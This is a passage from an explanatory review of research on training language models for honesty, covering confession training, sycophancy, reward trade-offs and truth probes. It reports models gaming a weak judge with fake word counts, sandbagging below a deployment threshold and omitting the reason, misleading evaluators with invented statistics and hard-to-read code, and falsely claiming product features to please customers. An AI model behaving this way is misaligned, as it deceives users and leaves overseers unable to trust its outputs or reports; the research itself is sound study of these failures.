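The argument is persuasive for faults that are easy to point to, but less so for misconduct that leaves few traces. A judge that accepts every denial it can't refute would accept most false denials of such misconduct, so the model would gain little by admitting it.

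Barak and colleagues tested the idea with an intentionally weak judge, which scored both the answers and the confessions. The model had to write texts with a set number of words in each sentence, and the judge was bad at counting. One user asked for a letter from a chef trying a new sport, with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whatever its real length. Such tricks worked, and the judge became worse during training at noticing when answers broke the rules. Over the same period, the accuracy of the confessions rose to almost 100%. In the chef example, the model reported that it had failed the word-count requirement and that the first sentence did not appear to have 12 words.

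This is the strongest evidence for the method, because the same weak judge had opposite effects on the two outputs. But the task suits confessions unusually well, because the rule is explicit, the violation is visible in the text, and a judge told which sentence to check needs to count only that one.

### Where confessions fall short

A broader test used situations that the confession training had not covered, each with its own definition of bad behaviour. When the model had behaved well, training made little difference because its reports were mostly correct even without it. When the model had behaved badly, training made it more likely to say that the behaviour had made it fail an objective, rather than that it was unsure whether the behaviour had occurred.

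Results got worse on one of these evaluations, which tests for sandbagging (underperforming on purpose) by telling the model that its developers won't deploy it if it scores above 50%. After training, the model more often admitted giving wrong answers without saying that it had done so to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues describe most of these cases as borderline, but the omission is important because a reader who learns only that the answers were wrong would mistake the sandbagging for lack of ability.

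Barak and colleagues also found that models are less likely to confess when they failed out of confusion than when they misbehaved on purpose. This follows from how the method rewards models, since a model that believes Sydney is the capital of Australia has nothing to confess. The method can therefore make a model more honest without making it more factually reliable.

Confessions also come after the model has acted, so they can reveal cheating to a developer but don't prevent it, and the model keeps any reward it got by cheating. The method can be used at scale, though, because the judge doesn't need correct answers to compare the report with. OpenAI could therefore add confessions to all of its reinforcement learning tasks, not only to special tests of honesty. A model would then have less opportunity to learn to confess only when it seems to be in a test.

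Because the report has a fixed format, a model may answer every question in it honestly and still leave out a problem that nobody thought to ask about. Its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, can reveal such a problem because it is not limited to set topics. Barak and colleagues had another language model try to detect whether factors such as a hint or a bias had influenced an answer. In many cases it did worse with confessions than with the chain of thought, although confessions improved its performance in some cases. The researchers regard the two as complementary, since confessions also work for models that write no chain of thought.

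## Conflicts between objectives, and ways of combining them

OpenAI rewarded a model's confessions separately from its task performance, because a model that loses reward for admitting a fault learns to hide it. Most training instead reduces everything the developers want to a single number. When that number measures only one quality, a model can get the highest score by behaving in ways the developers did not want.

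| What the reward measures | What scores best if nothing else counts | What users lose |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Guessing at every question | Warnings that the model doesn't know |
| Precision of claims | Stating one safe fact | Detail |
| Errors, with a heavy penalty | Refusing every question | Answers the model could have given |
| Human approval | Agreeing with the user and sounding sure | Unwelcome truths |

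Developers can spot guessing, thin answers and mass refusal by counting errors, claims and abstentions. A model trained on human approval is harder to check, because the people who approve its answers may not know whether the answers are right. If the model gets better at fooling them, its approval scores will rise even if its answers are no more accurate.

### Training on approval

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people typically compare a model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer. This reward model then scores the first model's answers during reinforcement learning. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether such training makes a model right more often or only more convincing. They used two tasks with known solutions. In one, the model answered a two-choice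 question about a long passage and argued for its answer. In the other, it wrote a Python program to solve a difficult problem.

For the questions, they tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two answers. For the programs, the model received a reward if its code passed the problem's two simplest tests. This resembles what people do, since evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

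Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program. They earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
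|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. The increases of 24.1% and 18.3% that the abstract reports for that column are in percentage points, and the relative increases are both about 60%. With the first reward, the readers ended up wrong 58.5% of the time on questions with two options, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

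The evaluators made at least as much effort with the trained model. Readers used their full three minutes either way, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. But the model had become better at deceiving them. Before training, it sometimes argued for one option and ended up defending the other, which revealed the deception. Afterwards, its arguments for wrong answers were consistent and used selective quotations or plausible invented statistics. Its faulty programs became harder to read, and some passed every test an evaluator wrote, whereas those from before training usually failed the first one.

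When Wen and colleagues trained on correctness instead of approval, the model became more accurate and its wrong answers misled people far less often. This points to the approval signal, rather than reinforcement learning itself, as the cause of the problem. The models had only 7 billion parameters, and readers with more time would presumably have caught more errors. But much of the feedback developers collect comes from anonymous users who spend even less time on an answer.

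Wen and colleagues did not measure what the model believed, so it could have been sincerely wrong and merely better at arguing. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, compared a model's claims with its beliefs. The title comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" for speech produced without regard to whether it is true. Their index of this indifference is

1 − |*r*|

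where *r* is the correlation between the probability the model gives a statement when asked about it in multiple-choice form and whether it asserts that statement. Suppose a model believes two statements at 90% and two others at 10%. If it asserts the first two and denies the others, *r* is 1 and the index is 0. If it does the reverse, it is lying systematically, but *r* is −1 and the index is still 0, because its claims depend entirely on its beliefs. If it asserts one statement from each pair, *r* is 0 and the index is 1.

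The main experiment took place in a simulated shop. An assistant could see a list of product features, while the customer saw only the prices and asked about one feature. Liang and colleagues varied whether the cheapest product had that feature, lacked it or had no entry for it. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B claimed that the product had the feature, before and after training for user satisfaction.

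| What the assistant's table showed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

In the bottom row, the assistant had access to the correct information, so ignorance can't explain the result. According to Liang and colleagues, the model's beliefs stayed fairly accurate, but its claims stopped reflecting them, and the index rose by 0.285. User satisfaction also rose. After training, over 80% of responses got the top rating, so a developer who watched only the ratings would have considered the training a success.

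Training also made the model more likely to palter, which means to mislead with statements that are literally true. An adviser palters by praising a fund's strong past returns and leaving out its risks. Liang and colleagues estimated how much each misleading habit reduced the value customers got from their purchases. Before training, paltering and unsupported claims did about equal harm. Afterwards, paltering did clearly more, so a checker that verifies each claim separately would miss the most damaging habit. This part of the evidence is weaker because another language model counted the cases of paltering, and people who labelled such language themselves agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict.

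A similar problem appeared in a released product in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that it acknowledged was too flattering. Infobae, an Argentine news site, reported that users had shared screenshots of ChatGPT praising whatever they wrote, and that one person said it had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine. OpenAI said it had given too much weight to immediate reactions, such as clicks on the thumbs-up button, and that the model had begun to give supportive but insincere answers.

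Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with or flatter the user, and users do little to discourage it. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes a study in *Science* in which chatbots were 49% more likely than people to affirm a user's point of view. Participants preferred sycophantic models to frank ones even when the sycophantic ones gave bad advice. The advice also left people less willing to apologise and more convinced they were right. Collecting more preference ratings like these would therefore reinforce the problem.

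### Training on style

Sycophancy can also increase when training does not reward approval. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) instructed a language model to rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style without changing their content. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and four open models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, to imitate the rewritten replies.

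All five models became less reliable. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.2 on a test of resistance to conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, so the relative increase was large, about 60% on average.

When Ibrahim and colleagues added short user statements to the same questions, the estimated gap in errors between the warm models and the originals depended on what the user had added.

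| Addition to the question | Extra errors of the warm models |
|---|---|
| None | 6.8 to 7.4 points, depending on the statistical model |
| An emotion (happiness, sadness or anger) | 8.9 points |
| Sadness | 11.9 points |
| Admiration for or deference to the model | 5.2 points |
| A false belief, such as "I think the answer is London" | 11.0 points |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

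A warm model is therefore least reliable with people who are sad or mistaken, who may be the ones who most need a correct answer. The abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, which can't be for the plain questions and seem to be for the harder conditions.

Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a direct, concise and emotionally neutral style. These cold models ranged from making 3 points more errors than the originals to making 13 points fewer, so the conversations and the training procedure probably don't explain the warm models' extra errors. The warm models' shorter answers don't explain much either, since adjusting for length still left a gap of 7 points. Prompting the two models to be warm had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

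The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, apart from one drop for the smallest model, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the problem. One plausible explanation is that people who write warmly also soften hard truths, and the models learned the two habits together from human text. The final version appeared in *Nature* as *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, according to the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want* (2026). The added "can" is sensible because developers who train for warmth and accuracy together might avoid the loss.

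On 29 October 2026, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free ChatGPT service, which was meant to give shorter and less flattering answers. According to Infobae, OpenAI acknowledged in an addendum to the model's system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) that this version made more factual errors than its predecessor on all six of its measures. If warmth causes errors, removing flattery might have been expected to reduce them. The predecessor, whose system card is OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), was only three weeks old. The new version still made fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Luna, the model from August.

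OpenAI showed the error rates only in a chart, but it gave figures for its health tests:

| | 7 October version | 29 October version |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, characters | 3,361 | 2,970 |
| HealthBench | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.7 | 48.7 |

Long answers tend to score better on HealthBench because they have more chances to mention what the graders look for, so OpenAI adjusts the score for length. In *GPT-5.6* (2026), its system card for the August models, the main score loses 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000. The new Luna's shorter answers would have raised its score by about 2.3 points at that rate, but the score still fell by 2.2, so brevity alone doesn't explain the drop.

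The factual errors support the same conclusion. In August, OpenAI reported the share of claims that were false and the share of responses with at least one false claim for each of three sets of prompts. These are probably the six measures in the October addendum. Shorter answers should lower the second rate because they contain fewer claims that could be false. If 2% of claims are false, about 45% of answers with 30 independent claims contain an error, compared with 41% of answers with 26. A rise in both rates suggests that individual claims became less reliable.

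It is unclear why OpenAI's update lowered factual reliability. The update changed both length and tone, and perhaps other things that OpenAI didn't describe, so it doesn't show that flattery protects against error. The cold models of Ibrahim and colleagues are better evidence on that question, and they lost little or no accuracy. The update does show that developers can improve a released model's style and lower its factual reliability in the same step.

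### Weighted sums and the best trade-offs

The obvious remedy is to reward several qualities at once. Developers usually add them up:

total = *w* × truthfulness + (1 − *w*) × helpfulness

The weight *w* sets how much truthfulness counts. OpenAI's length adjustment is a weighted sum of this kind, and so are the rewards that combine a long answer's precision, detail and relevance.

A weighted sum can't reach every reasonable compromise. Suppose training could produce three models with these scores:

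| | Truthfulness | Helpfulness | Total, *w* = 0.4 | Total, *w* = 0.57 | Total, *w* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Neither A nor C beats B on both qualities. All three are therefore on the Pareto front, meaning that no available model is better on one quality without being worse on the other. But no weight selects B, because it beats A only if *w* is below 0.5 and beats C only if *w* is above 0.64. As a developer raises the weight on truthfulness, the model with the highest weighted score changes directly from C to A at about 0.57. A developer who sees behaviour change this abruptly may conclude that no compromise exists, even though B is one. This may have happened with the small Granite model that went from never abstaining to always abstaining as the reward for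 abstention rose.

B loses because it lies below the straight line between A and C. Sending half of all questions to A and half to C would give an average truthfulness of 0.725 and an average helpfulness of 0.60, both better than B, so B is unnecessary if only the averages matter. But each user would get either a very cautious answer or an unreliable one. B is the only option for someone who needs at least 0.6 on truthfulness and 0.5 on helpfulness every time.

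Alternating between models makes more sense if the choice of model depends on the question. For example, model A could answer questions about medicine doses and model C could suggest names for a cat. This requires a way to recognise risky questions, which the weight doesn't provide.

### Alternatives to fixed weights

A developer may find it easier to name a minimum than a weight, for example by asking for the most helpful model whose truthfulness is at least 0.60. Among the three models above, this rule picks B. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains models under a limit of this sort. It uses separate human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness to train a reward model and a cost model. Reinforcement learning then maximises

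reward − λ × (cost − limit)

and adjusts λ along the way. While the average cost is above the limit, λ rises and harm counts for more. Once the cost is below the limit, λ falls.

At any moment, however, this method maximizes a weighted sum with λ as the weight, so it also fails to select B. With a minimum truthfulness of 0.60, the best mixture is 22% A and 78% C. Its average truthfulness is exactly 0.60 and its helpfulness is 0.77, but more than three quarters of the answers come from C, which scores only 0.50 on truthfulness. A minimum average therefore guarantees little to any individual user. Rewarding the lower of the two scores would select B, whose lower score is 0.55, compared with 0.30 for A and 0.50 for C.

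Dai and colleagues tested Safe RLHF on helpfulness and harmlessness, so their results offer no direct evidence about honesty. Using it to train honesty would require a cost model that detects falsehoods. If that model were trained on hurried human judgements, it would miss the same convincing errors that Wen and colleagues' evaluators accepted.

Multi-objective direct preference optimisation (MODPO), from Zhou and colleagues in 2023, adds a second goal to DPO, the preference tuning described earlier for long answers. It subtracts a margin for the goals that the preference labels don't cover. With one such goal, truthfulness, its loss for a pair of answers is

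−log σ( (β/*w*ₚ) × Δ − (*w*ₜ/*w*ₚ) × (*t*_w − *t*_l) )

- Δ is how much training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer, minus the same figure for the other answer;
- *t*_w and *t*_l are the truthfulness scores of the preferred answer and the other one;
- *w*ₚ and *w*ₜ are the weights on preference and truthfulness;
- β and σ have the same meaning as in DPO.

Suppose the two weights are equal and raters prefer a flattering answer that scores 0.2 for truthfulness to a frank one that scores 0.9. At the start of training Δ is 0, so the number inside σ is +0.7 and the push towards the flattering answer is proportional to 1 − σ(0.7), or 0.33. If the raters had preferred the frank answer, the number would be −0.7 and the push 0.67. A pair therefore has about twice the influence when the preferred answer is also the more truthful one. But the push from a single pair never changes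 direction, so if raters choose flattery every time, MODPO still moves the model towards flattery, only more slowly.

Zhou and colleagues tested MODPO on two tasks, one of which was long-form question answering with factuality among the goals. They reported that it matched or outperformed reinforcement learning with several rewards and needed about a third of the computation. However, it optimises the same weighted sum, so it can miss the same compromises between objectives.

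Both methods need a new round of training for each setting of the weights. Ramé and colleagues proposed a way around this in 2023, which they called rewarded soups. They fine-tune one copy of a model for each reward, starting from the same point, and then average the copies' internal weights number by number:

θ = λ × θ₁ + (1 − λ) × θ₂

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the parameters of the two specialists, and changing λ immediately gives a new model. Averaging usually works for copies fine-tuned from the same starting point because their parameters stay close enough, whereas averaging two unrelated networks would produce nonsense.

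In their summarisation tests, one reward was for complete summaries and the other was for factual ones. The averaged models generally scored on or above a straight line between the specialists' scores. If that held for A and C, an equal average of the two would score at least 0.725 on truthfulness and 0.60 on helpfulness. Unlike alternation, averaging would also produce a single model, which might give intermediate answers instead of extreme ones. An automatic reward model produced the factuality scores, so some of the gain could reflect that model's biases rather than better factuality. Averaging also can't remove a fault that both specialists share.

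Rewards also come on different scales, which causes a problem even before anyone chooses weights. In GRPO, the algorithm used in most of the abstention experiments, developers normally add the rewards and then compare each answer's total with the group's average. Liu and colleagues (2026) showed that this can erase differences between answers. They proposed GDPO, which normalises each reward separately before adding them. The table applies both procedures to four invented answers, with truth scored 0 or 1 and approval scored from 0 to 10.

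| Answer | Truth | Approval | Advantage if rewards are added first | Sum of separate advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False and flattering | 0 | 9 | +1.34 | +0.63 |
| True and well liked | 1 | 7 | +0.45 | +1.00 |
| True but less liked | 1 | 6 | −0.45 | +0.18 |
| False and less liked | 0 | 6 | −1.34 | −1.82 |

If the rewards are added before they are normalised, approval dominates because its scores vary more, and training most strongly reinforces the false and flattering answer. Normalising each reward separately before adding them gives a true answer the highest total. GDPO then rescales the totals across the whole batch, which doesn't change their order.

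Separate normalisation can also exaggerate trivial differences. If three answers have an approval score of 7.0 and the fourth has 7.1, the fourth gets an approval advantage of +1.73, more than any answer in the table gets for being true. Liu and colleagues also suggest rewarding an easy goal only when the model has met a harder one. If approval counted only for true answers, the four totals would be 0, 8, 7 and 0, and flattery could no longer make up for a falsehood. This is probably the most promising idea here for honesty, but it requires a reliable way to check whether answers are true. Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on tool use, mathematics and programming, where such checks exist, and did not measure honesty.

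### Goals that improve together

Trade-offs are unavoidable only for a model already on the front. A model that scores 0.45 on truthfulness and 0.25 on helpfulness could move to A, B or C and improve on both.

OpenAI's August release looks like a move of this kind. OpenAI compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.5 Instant, the ChatGPT model it replaced, on three sets of difficult prompts: conversations that depend heavily on facts, conversations in which users had flagged errors, and medical, legal and financial questions. Sol's factual error rate was roughly 60% lower on all three. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna's rate was over 60% lower on the medical, legal and financial questions and about 30% lower on the other two sets. OpenAI also reports that, on medical, legal and financial prompts, responses with at least one error were 68% less common with Sol and 62% less common with Luna.

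At least in the health tests, Sol made these gains without saying less of value. Its score on HealthBench rose from 51.4 to 55.0 while its average answer fell from 1,922 to 1,514 characters. On HealthBench Professional, which covers questions from clinicians, its score rose from 38.4 to 54.0 with slightly longer answers. The pattern continued in September. Help Net Security's *GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Sol made about half as many factual mistakes as its predecessor. Its answers in technical conversations were slightly shorter, and it did better on tests of whether a model makes misleading claims about its coding work.

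All of these figures come from OpenAI, and each compares two models that differ in many ways. They show that accuracy, brevity and usefulness can rise together when the underlying model improves, but we can't tell from them which training caused the gains. Luna's October update came only three weeks after its predecessor and probably involved a much smaller change, which may be why its style improved but its accuracy fell.

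Controlled experiments give better evidence about training. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead of approval, their model became more accurate and less misleading. RLCR improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. In both cases the reward depended on whether the answer was correct, and the model could not make up for a wrong answer by pleasing someone.

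## What models represent internally about truth

Rewarding correct answers helps only if the model sometimes produces them. A model that keeps getting a question wrong may lack the fact, or it may have the fact stored but fail to state it. Further training might bring out a stored fact, but if the fact is missing, the best outcome is for the model to say "I don't know". Researchers can't tell which is the case from the model's answers alone, so they also examine its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text.

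### Training and testing a probe

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property such as truth from the activations. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use the standard recipe. They feed the model statements with known labels, such as "The city of Paris is in France". At each layer, or stage of processing, they record the activation vector *h* at the final full stop, where the model can draw on the whole sentence. The probe then estimates

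P(true) = σ(*w* · (*h* − μ))

Here μ is the average activation over the training statements, and σ is the logistic function. Training adjusts the vector *w* until the estimates fit the labels. This vector is called the "truth direction" because activations further along it get a higher estimate. If the product inside the brackets is 1.5, the probe estimates an 82% chance that the statement is true.

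A probe's high score on new statements of the kind it was trained on shows only that something in the activations correlates with the labels. Researchers therefore also test transfer by measuring the probe's AUROC on a different kind of statement.

Marks and Tegmark reported in 2024 that truth directions carried over between topics and sentence structures. Levinstein and Herrmann found in the same year that earlier classifiers failed on negated statements. Bürger and colleagues proposed that models use two directions, one that follows truth regardless of wording and one that reverses when the sentence contains "not".

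Poulis and colleagues found that whether probes trained on simple affirmative statements also work on negated ones depends on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, these probes were almost perfect on affirmative statements from layer 4. But on negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, so they ranked false statements above true ones almost every time. A probe that detected whether two names belong together would do this, since "Paris is not in Australia" is true although the names don't match. The reversal disappeared in the middle layers. Bürger and colleagues had studied layer 12, which seems to be a transitional stage.

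Even in later layers, the direction did not generalize to every kind of statement. Truth became readable later in the network for arithmetic and counting than for simple facts, and transfer got worse when a statement took several steps to check. Telling the model to judge correctness also changed the direction and sometimes improved transfer to factual statements.

All these probes classified sentences that researchers had written, but Orgad and colleagues (2024) studied answers that models generate themselves. According to *Not One Belief* (2026), they found that information about correctness was concentrated in the exact words of the answer, and that probes transferred poorly between datasets. Developers therefore can't assume that a probe trained on trivia will detect false medical claims.

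### True, false and neither

A probe with only two labels must classify a statement as true or false even if the model has no information about it. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) tested probes on 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, using statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Earlier two-label probes often confidently classified such statements as true or false, even when an added procedure let them abstain.

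Their alternative trains separate classifiers for true, false and neither, and combines the results into three probabilities. It examines every fragment of the sentence instead of only the last, because a statement such as "The city of Riga is in Latvia" doesn't become true until the word "Latvia". This method was more accurate and transferred better between statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. The directions for true and false were not exact opposites, so a statement that scores low for truth doesn't necessarily score high for falsehood.

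Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also shifted the activations along each probe's direction and measured whether the correct continuation gained more probability than a random one. Their "true" direction had the largest effect, 0.44 on a standardised scale. The direction from Bürger and colleagues transferred much less well but still reached 0.41, so a direction can influence what a model writes without representing truth in general.

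The examples in the "neither" class all contain invented names, so the classifier may have learned to detect unfamiliar names instead of missing evidence. A model can also lack evidence about a familiar name, for example when it has learned a great deal about a city but not who its mayor is.

### Knowledge that a model does not state

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked whether models hold more facts than they express. They define knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones:

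*K* = pairs in which the right answer scores higher ÷ all pairs of a right and a wrong answer

The score can be external, such as the probability that the model generates the answer, or that it outputs "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. It can also be internal, computed by a probe from the model's activations for the question and answer together. A model has hidden knowledge if the internal score gives a clearly higher *K* than every external score.

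One of their questions is which company makes the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The table shows how the scores for Gemma 2 9B ranked six possible answers.

| Answer | Right or wrong | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | Wrong | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Right | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | Wrong | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
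| BMW engines | Wrong | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | Wrong | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Volvo Buses | Right | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| *K* | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The probe ranks the answers correctly in all eight pairs, although it gives "Volvo" only an 8% chance of being right. It is more useful here for comparing answers than for judging a single answer.

The full test had about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers per question from each of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and added the right answer if it was missing. They trained the probe on other questions, mostly ones the model could answer. The probe's *K* was on average 40% higher than the best external score's, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% higher for Gemma.

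On 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was right. On 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one although the model never produced it. Choosing the sampled answer with the highest probe score raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. It would have been 32.0% if the right answer had always been among the candidates.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, looked for the same gap in larger models without reading their activations. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A model "encodes" a fact if it can supply the missing detail after reading the original text that leads up to it. It "knows" the fact if it can also answer four questions about it without that text. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 26% to 34% when they answered directly. When they reasoned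 first, the failures fell to 11% or 12%.

Part of the gap comes from the definitions. A model counts as encoding a fact if it passes at least one of two tests, but it counts as knowing the fact only if it passes all of four tests. If it had an independent 90% chance of passing each test, it would encode 99% of the facts and know only 66%. Results on real questions about the same fact are not independent, so the effect is smaller in practice, but the gap still shouldn't be read as the share of facts that the model has stored but can't recall.

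The comparison between popular and obscure facts is stronger evidence. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited pages and 94.5% from the least visited, but it recalled 84.6% of the encoded popular facts and only 63.3% of the encoded obscure ones. When reasoning models were able to reason, they also recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly, and a much smaller share of the facts they hadn't encoded. This suggests that reasoning helps models find stored facts, rather than only helping them guess.

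Reinforcement learning can improve recall too. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) concludes that it makes a model reliably give correct answers that it previously sampled only rarely, without adding new facts. But the model has to sample the correct answer at least occasionally during training. If the answer appears once in 1,000 attempts, a group of eight samples has less than a 1% chance of containing it. This kind of training therefore mostly can't help with facts that the probe can identify but the model never generates.

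A developer can also make an answer easier for a model to retrieve by supplying its beginning. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) proposes giving the model the first fragment of the right answer and, for comparison, equally likely beginnings of wrong answers. A model that completes only the right one probably has some record of the fact.

### Why a learned fact stays narrow

A model may recall a fact in one direction but not the other. In an example from Calderon and colleagues, a model can state that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club but can't name the famous band that played its first gig there. Berglund and colleagues named this the reversal curse after finding that models trained on "A is B" often failed to answer questions about B.

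Kaplan and colleagues found that forgetting depends on how much internal representations overlap. This suggests why training on a sentence that begins with "Oasis" may hardly affect how the model answers a question that mentions only the Boardwalk. The sentence trains the model to continue from "Oasis" to "Boardwalk", but the question starts from a different representation.

Calderon and colleagues found that the problem persists in recent models. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse. In multiple-choice tests, reverse questions were no harder, which they interpret as a sign that the model has the association in both directions. That conclusion seems too strong, because if the options include Oasis, the model can start from "Oasis" and recall the Boardwalk, so it may not need the reverse association. Reasoning similarly lets a model propose a band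 and check it, and it narrowed GPT-5's gap from nine points to two.

Knowledge editing, which changes selected facts in a trained model, raises a wider version of this problem. Changing one fact should also change the facts that depend on it, and researchers call these consequences ripple effects. Suppose a developer edits a model so that Oasis played their first gig at the Cavern Club in Liverpool:

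| Question | Answer before the edit | Consistent answer afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Where did Oasis play their first gig? | The Boardwalk | The Cavern Club |
| In which city was that gig? | Manchester | Liverpool |
| Which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk? | Oasis | Not Oasis |
| Which city do Oasis come from? | Manchester | Manchester |

An edit that changes only the top answer leaves the model contradicting itself, but one that spreads too far could wrongly place the whole band in Liverpool. Ordinary fine-tuning has the same problem. If the training data contains only the top question, it gives no direct signal about the others. Ren and colleagues require consistent answers to related questions before they count an answer as a belief, so a model that still names Manchester as the city of the gig hasn't clearly acquired a new belief.

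### Familiar names and false confidence

Some internal signals reflect how familiar a subject is, which is different from whether an answer is true. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) identified directions that distinguish known from unknown people, places and other entities. Shifting a chat model's activations along these directions could make it refuse questions about familiar entities or invent details about unfamiliar ones. The directions came from the base model, which suggests that chat training reused an existing mechanism.

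In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In a conversation with a user, features that lead to "I can't answer" are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. The model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but responds that it doesn't have the information when asked about an unknown "Michael Batkin". When the researchers activated the known-name features for Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport.

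A familiar name can also switch off the refusal by mistake. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write. It seems to have recognised his name without knowing his publications. When the researchers strongly suppressed the known-name features, the model eventually declined to answer. This explanation is incomplete, because activating the unknown-name features did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan. Many of the interventions also had to be unusually strong.

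In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) found a similar weakness in probes. A model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago is wrong, but it draws on a real association between Obama and the city. To find such errors, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the prompt. They counted an error as "associated" if this changed the model's prediction more than it did for the average correct answer. They then trained probes to separate each kind of error from correct answers, and trained Llama-3-8B to decline questions that led to each kind.

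| | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the best probe | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| AUROC of the answer's probability | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Share declined after training on such errors | 33% | 82% |

Even in the easier case, training on unassociated errors also made the model decline 29.5% of the questions it had answered correctly. Associated errors were most common for popular subjects, where they made up about 29% of all errors. A model trained to say "I don't know" may therefore become careful about obscure people but remain overconfident about famous ones.

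Cheang and colleagues conclude that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, not whether the result is true. Their method somewhat favours this conclusion, because they selected the associated errors for behaving like correct answers when they blocked the name. But altering other parts of the computation also affected these errors and correct answers similarly. The best probe's AUROC of 0.69 is above chance, so the internal states still contain some information about correctness.

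This is a serious objection to probes that compare answers to different questions, because they can score well by recognising obscure subjects. It matters less for *Inside-Out*, which compares answers to the same question, so the subject's familiarity can't explain the ranking. In the Volvo example, the probe also ranked the right answers above BMW, a wrong answer with a strong association. There is therefore fairly good evidence that models hold some facts they fail to state, but weak evidence for a general detector of truth.

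Neither result shows that a probe detects belief. Researchers label the training statements by whether they are actually true, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out that the model's own knowledge may differ from those labels. If a model consistently outputs the statement that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a probe for belief should mark it true and a probe for truth should mark it false. Researchers need cases like this, where the model believes something false, to tell the two kinds of probe apart.

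### Training on internal signals

A probe doesn't have to read belief to be useful in training, as long as it predicts errors. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes as a cheap substitute for a fact-checker. They work at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks, and they trained Gemma-3-12B-IT in four steps:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, checked claims in the model's long answers and assessed its attempts to repair them. Probes learned to predict these judgements from the activations.
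2. During reinforcement learning, one probe located claims and another flagged those that were probably false.
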